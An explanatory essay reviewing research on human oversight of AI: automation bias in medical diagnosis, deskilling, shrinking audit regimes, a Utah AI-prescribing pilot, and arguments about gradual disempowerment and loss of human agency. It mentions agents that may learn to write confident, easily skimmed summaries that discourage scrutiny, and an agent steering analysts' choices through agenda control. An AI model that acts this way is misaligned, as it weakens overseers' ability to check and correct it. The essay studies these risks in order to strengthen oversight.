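*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system malfunctioning. In the study, 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's advice.

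The participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the sound wave shown on the screen came from a different recording, which was another sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the system's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound first and could change their answer after seeing the system's. Researchers call this kind of requirement "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think before they can rely on a machine.

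Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in the last ten, so participants' final answers matched its wrong answer 42% of the time. They would have made some of those mistakes without the system. But their unaided first answers did not become less accurate as the experiment went on, so harder recordings cannot explain the decline.

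Only six participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

In the last ten recordings, participants who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it protects people.

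Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the machine. Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers understand a system's capacities, and an accuracy figure is an obvious way to do that. But a figure from past tests could mislead overseers if the system later breaks.

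The experiment differed from a clinic in ways that could matter. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, and participants could not order an ultrasound scan as a doctor with a real patient could. Real systems may fail more gradually, which would make the decline harder to notice. Doctors on a ward are also busier than these participants were.

One person may miss even a large decline in a program's accuracy. A doctor who doesn't learn the right answers can judge a program only by how often they disagree with it. Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the program's. In ten cases, they will disagree with it about 2.6 times if it is 90% accurate and 4.4 times if it is 60% accurate, a difference the doctor could attribute to chance.

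A hospital that recorded its doctors' first answers in 200 cases would expect 52 disagreements with the good program and 88 with the bad one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Having doctors judge first could help the hospital detect a fault even if it does not help the individual doctor. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better able than busy physicians to notice malfunctions.

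### When people and AI do better together

Human review can succeed by making decisions more accurate than the AI's alone, or at least no less accurate than a person's alone. In the heart-sound trial, participants with AI did worse than the system while it worked well. Once the system deteriorated, they did better than it did, but worse than people working without AI.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI generally did better than people working without it. But on average they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*.

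The outcome depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, though few of the experiments tested content creation.

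Other medical studies mostly set an easier test by comparing doctors with and without AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists judged each case before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%, because correct advice raised it by 3% while wrong advice lowered it by 7%. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, four cardiologists got better at recognising a dangerously narrowed heart valve. That analysis left out a fifth reader whose accuracy had worsened, so it probably overstates what a whole department would gain. The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence that a well-designed combination of doctors and AI can beat standard care, but it did not test the AI reading alone.

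As AI systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and routine human review will more often make decisions less accurate. Review may still be worth keeping as a safeguard against system failure. In the heart-sound trial, it lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the system was working well and raised it by 58 when the system failed completely. If those were the only two possibilities, review would improve average accuracy only if the system failed completely more than about 13% of the time. Real systems should fail much less often than that, so a hospital would need another reason for review, such as failures that are especially harmful.

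### Comparing remedies

The table lists five ways to improve review, starting with those that have the most direct evidence.

| Remedy | What researchers have found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the machine's answer | No reliable improvement, and sometimes more agreement with wrong answers | Strong: many experiments |
| Displays of the machine's confidence | People adjust their trust, but decisions do not reliably improve | Fairly strong |
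| Independent first judgement | Less over-reliance in some experiments, no benefit in others | Moderate and mixed |
| Planted test errors | They can measure vigilance, and practice with feedback may improve it | Weak: mostly from other kinds of work |
| Audits of overrides | They can show whether overrides help, but not yet that auditing improves them | Weak as a remedy |

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The tool's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, laypeople would benefit overall as long as the tool was right more than 62% of the time. Physicians did not show the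 same pattern, so training in a subject may offer some protection.

Even with medical training, clinicians are not reliably protected from bad AI advice by explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an older experiment in which deliberately biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its advice, their accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

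*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) studied the effect of showing people an AI's confidence in its predictions. People appropriately relied on the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their decisions were no more accurate. A low-confidence warning helps only if the person can do better than the AI on that case, and people often find the same cases hard as the AI does.

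Designers can also use nudges, which steer people's attention without taking away any choice. Researchers tried them with 72 physicians in a June 2026 trial. A nudge, like a general warning to trust a program less, can do net harm if it also makes physicians reject good advice.

Having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's has worked better outside the heart-sound trial. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with lower-carbohydrate ones. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received a suggestion with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Ingredients may be easier to reason about than a faint murmur, which could be why thinking first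 helped more.

Airport security software has long inserted pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test screeners. In laboratory searches of simulated luggage, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people were more likely to miss weapons when they were rare. Short bursts of practice with many weapons and immediate feedback reduced the problem. A benefits office could similarly plant false debts among the cases its clerks review, as long as it removed them before any letter went out. It would need to plant many to measure a clerk's detection rate accurately, because a clerk who catches 14 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate from about 50% to 90%.

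Auditing only overrides can mislead, because it misses every case in which a reviewer wrongly accepted the machine's answer. Staff may also stop overriding if they know that only overrides attract attention. An auditor who also checks a random sample of accepted results avoids both problems.

### Overseeing AI agents

Overseeing an AI agent is harder than reviewing a single score, because the agent may take hundreds of steps and ask for permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues argue that such agents produce more material than anyone can follow, and that people who keep approving requests eventually stop reading them. They also contend that this oversight weakens the skills it requires. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny.

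Their paper is an argument supported by earlier research, not an experiment. It groups its proposals under six headings:

| Proposal | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view first, or say what evidence would change their mind | Mixed results for recording a view first |
| Decision design | The agent has fixed limits, and users review related actions together | Mostly borrowed from research on other systems |
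| Behavioural monitoring | Managers track review times and disagreement, and plant errors | Planted errors have some support from luggage screening |
| Training | Staff regularly work without AI and learn what errors to expect | Training reduced some errors in Skitka's experiment |
| Workload | Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks | Evidence from fatigue research, but little on agents |
| Role design | Experts review, and do not gain from approving | Plausible but largely untested for agents |

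Two of the monitoring ideas are new and untested. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring also has drawbacks. An employer could use the data to judge staff, and staff who knew that short review times looked bad could leave a case open without reading it.

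One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the person has to authorise its plan while the plan is already running. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn. Pilots learned to manage complex automation with the help of simulators and incident reports, which most users of AI agents don't have.

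Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. That may be true of agents with a long, tested record, and some of the proposals would have people spend less time reviewing the agents' safest actions. But an agent that can edit a hospital's records still needs limits that do not depend on a tired person reading every request. The hospital could, for example, prevent the agent from permanently deleting anything, so that a careless approval would be easier to undo.

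## From single handovers to lasting loss of oversight

If reviewers at a hospital or welfare office rarely find mistakes in an AI system's decisions, managers have good reason to give them less to review. Each cut may be sensible at the time, but it leaves managers with less evidence for judging the next one. Over the years, the institution could lose both the ability to check the system and the skill to work without it.

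### How fewer checks make a system look better

Suppose an office uses a program to decide 10,000 benefit claims a month, and 2% of the decisions are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the cases they examine. The office then cuts its checks to a random tenth of cases, and later the program's error rate doubles:

| | Errors the program makes | Errors the reviewers find | Errors that reach claimants |
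|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every case | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Reviewers check a tenth | 200 | 12 | 188 |
| Reviewers check a tenth, and the error rate has doubled | 400 | 24 | 376 |

A manager who looks only at the number of errors found will see it drop from 120 to 12 and may conclude that the program has improved. Even after the error rate doubles, reviewers find only a fifth as many errors as they did at the start, although nearly five times as many wrong decisions now reach claimants. If the manager had cut the checks further, to 100 cases a month, reviewers would have found no errors in about three months out of ten, even at the original error rate.

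The falling count makes the program look reliable, which seems to justify fewer checks, and fewer checks lower the count again. This can happen even if nobody in the office starts with a high opinion of machines. A manager who revises beliefs slowly, as people did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, may also give little weight to a rise from 12 to 24.

The office can avoid the mistake by dividing the errors found by the number of cases checked. Twelve errors in 1,000 cases is the same rate as 120 in 10,000, and 24 in 1,000 is twice that rate. But this works only if the office picks the cases at random. If reviewers see only the cases that the program marks as uncertain, they learn nothing about its mistakes in the other cases.

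The office also needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. If they became careless and caught only 30% just as the error rate doubled, they would still find 12 errors a month. The office can detect such a decline by planting errors, or by having a separate team with more time decide a random sample of cases from scratch. If that team missed nothing, it would find about 20 errors in 1,000 cases at the old rate and 40 at the new one, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large.

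The precision of such an audit depends mostly on how many cases the team checks, and hardly at all on what share of the total that is. A large office can therefore stop checking most cases and still know its error rate, while a small one may have to keep checking a large share.

### Skills that fade without practice

An audit can show that a program is failing, but people can take over from it only if they still know how to do the work. Airlines have worried about this for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without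 a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

Pilots' skill at manual control may also fade. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots get fewer landings to practise on, so a pilot with thousands of flying hours may have spent very few of them flying by hand. The pilots' jobs determined how much practice they had, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result.

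In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, when conditions allow, to maintain their manual skills. Airlines can use this kind of remedy only while the industry still has instructors, simulators and pilots who learned to fly without automation.

In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced a program for spotting growths during colonoscopies at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the three months before the program arrived with the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and the measure was how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

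| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the program | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the program | 734 | 25.3% |

After the program arrived, doctors working without it had a detection rate 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but other differences between the two periods might, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The doctors may have been busier, since the clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The patients may also have differed.

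The last row of the table shows that doctors found fewer adenomas in the second period even with the program's help, which suggests that something besides lost skill lowered the rate. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit that might disappear much faster than a lost skill could return. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have both groups work without it.

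Even if the decline is real, using AI could be better for patients overall. In the randomised trial of colonoscopies that Sánchez describes, doctors found growths in many more patients when a program helped them. Lost skill would matter mainly when the program was unavailable or wrong, which is when a hospital relies on its doctors to spot problems themselves.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from approved treatments that people apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

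| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation |

For the last stage, ABC News describes a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. To reach the next stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

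There is a good case that this is careful calibration. The condition is mild, the list of drugs is short, and physicians reduce their checks only after seeing results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits permission to 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. Stevens reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) that the state's programme includes outside evaluators. The hospitals that used a sepsis program before anyone had independently evaluated it took far less care.

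But the pilot could also start a process in which oversight only decreases. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that oversight would become less rigorous after the second stage. He hoped to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and saw promise in other areas, such as urinary tract infections. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that the state's three new pilots could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

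An earlier dispute shows how hard it can be to stop such a programme. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to a pilot in which another company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason was sound in April, but it would no longer apply in the second phase, when clinicians review renewals only after the system has issued them, or in the third, when they check only a random sample. The state also said it could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe.

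Nolla's targets provide limited evidence of safety. If 3% of patients suffered serious harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Agreement with physicians is also an uncertain measure, because physicians who see the system's prescription before forming their own view may approve it too readily. And a 10% sample could be too small to reveal a rise in errors. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, a physician would review 100 of them. If the error rate then doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in that sample would rise from two to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

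What Utah does over the next year should help to show which description is right:

| Event | Careful calibration | One-way path |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians find a serious error | They return to approving prescriptions in advance | The company changes the program and the checks stay as they are |
| The number of patients grows | The sample stays random and large enough to estimate the error rate | Managers report only how many errors they found |
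| The company adds teenagers or new drugs | The new group starts at stage 1 | The new group starts at stage 3 |
| The pilot ends in October 2027 | The state compares results with ordinary care and is willing to let permission lapse | The state renews it because patients have come to depend on it |

Outsiders should be able to follow some of this, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, expects companies to report publicly which phase a pilot is in and when it changed phase. But a pilot that only ever moves forward may simply have gone well, so outsiders would learn more from a written rule for returning to an earlier phase than from the dates alone, especially because any amendment to Nolla's safety protocol needs the company's signature as well as the state's.

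### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Acne cream is a long way from the government of a country. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary handovers could nevertheless add up to a permanent loss of human influence, without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

| Premise | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to | Shops sell coffee because people want it and have money to spend |
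| 2. People keep these systems on their side by deliberate acts, such as voting, and by being needed | Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled workers |
| 3. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, people lose influence of both kinds | A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please voters |
| 4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Software gets better at making entertainment addictive |
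| 5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others | Companies spend their profits on lobbying against regulation |
| 6. Together, these changes could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes | People cannot afford land and energy that AI companies also want |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. The first could make it harder to see the second coming, because incomes and public services might be improving while people lost the means to defend them.

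The fifth premise counters the hope that one system will correct another. If AI took over most jobs, the state could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would have money again, but the problem would move from the economy to politics, because they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

The third premise is probably the most open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues support it by pointing to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people whose work they no longer need. Neither example fully answers the argument, because Norway still needs people to staff its police and ministries, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet stopped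 needing most of its people, so the historical evidence is only indirect.

People lose oversight mainly because AI becomes better or cheaper than they are at most tasks, and because organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Mistaken beliefs about machines play a small part. A company might understand exactly what its AI system can and cannot do and still hand over its purchasing decisions because its rivals have done so. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

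Overestimating machines could speed up this process, but competition would sometimes slow it down. A company that delegates to a bad system loses money and may go back to employing people. A welfare office has no competitor, and its mistakes mostly hurt claimants rather than the office itself. Overestimating machines is therefore likely to matter more in public bodies than in competitive markets.

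Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value people give up under a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Measuring who can decide

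A decline in human influence would be easier to stop if people could measure it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring it with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. In that theory, a group is a "decisive coalition" if its members can settle a question whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is "minimal" if losing any single member would stop it from being decisive.

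Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. A board that decides by majority vote shows what these measures capture:

| Voting members | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Only people | Only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after the board abolishes two seats | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
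| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. The third and fourth rows show AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group. With two AI systems on the board, the three people can still outvote them, but only if all three agree. When a third AI system replaces another person, the remaining two people can no longer decide anything by themselves.

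A third pathway is agenda control. Suppose all five board members are people, but an AI system reads 50 proposals and shows them only two. Counting only the votes would put this board in the first row, even though the system ruled out 48 proposals that the members never saw. A useful measure would therefore have to treat the choice of options as a decision too. The agent in Anthropic's trial had similar influence when it steered the analysts' earlier choices.

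The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is a loss of human agency when that coalition leaves people out. If the board required unanimity, its only minimal coalition would be the whole board, so no member would be left out. Identifying a loss of agency therefore requires knowing who the coalitions' members are, as well as how many coalitions there are.

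In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state. AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are practical judgements. The mathematics can describe how far an institution is from the end state, but not how likely the institution is to reach it.

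The model works the same way whatever leads people to delegate. A board might give AI systems three votes because it overrates them, because they are better, or because rival companies have done it. Moon and Boudreaux therefore provide no evidence that mistaken belief causes the loss of oversight, and their measures do not assume that it does.

Applying the measures could be difficult, because the person with formal authority is often not the one making the decision. If a judge signs every order unread, the program is in effect deciding the cases. Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI, how much time they have and how many tasks a system handles. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own, as they were in the Polish job centres. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A hospital could run a ward without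 its program for a day, which would show more directly than override rates whether the handover could still be reversed.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that people do reverse handovers. Australia ended Robodebt, the hospital in Ann Arbor dropped its formula, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits. Algorithm aversion may make some individual decisions worse, but it could also protect a society from delegating too much.

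These reversals depended on conditions that may not last. Australia had tribunals that could understand the fault and staff who could assess debts by hand, and reversal still took more than four years. The hospital had clinicians ready to take over. Scandals tend to expose systems that visibly fail, but Kulveit and colleagues worry most about systems that do their tasks well while people lose influence over the whole. In the study by Zehnle and colleagues, average aversion to AI had fallen close to zero in the most recent years. Even so, these reversals are good evidence that the process is not automatic, and they suggest which abilities an institution should preserve.

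A second objection is that justified delegation is not a loss. People who let an autopilot hold a course, or let AI help to read a mammogram, are getting what they want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this by not counting dependence or temporary delegation as disempowerment. On its definition, people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, as long as they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. A loss of agency must also be permanent to count as disempowerment. A country could therefore delegate most of its medical decisions without being disempowered, if it could take them back.

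Good decisions by individuals to rely on AI can still erode the ability to reverse them. Researchers at MIT have modelled how this could happen. In their model, people learn less for themselves when AI gives them accurate answers, and their learning also maintains the knowledge that everyone shares. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model also has a tipping point, a level of shared knowledge that a community has to stay above. Shared knowledge can be lost even if nobody in the model overrates the AI. It is only a model, though, and the Polish colonoscopy study is weak evidence that professionals lose skills so quickly.

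Finally, findings about single decisions may not apply to whole societies. A student who follows a faulty flight aid shows little about how a parliament would respond to AI over 30 years. Individual mistakes can cancel out, and courts, elections, journalists and competitors can correct many of the rest. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that their argument starts from incentives and never relied on such experiments. It would then have to rest on historical comparisons and economic reasoning, without support from the experiments.

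Mistakes are less likely to cancel out when many institutions use the same system. Anthropic's agent nearly always made the same choices when it had no assigned preferences, so a thousand offices that relied on it could share its errors. The people who might correct those errors could be relying on it too, as when a journalist uses the same model as the ministry they are investigating. Researchers could now measure how often this happens by recording which systems public bodies use and whether their auditors, courts and critics use the same ones.
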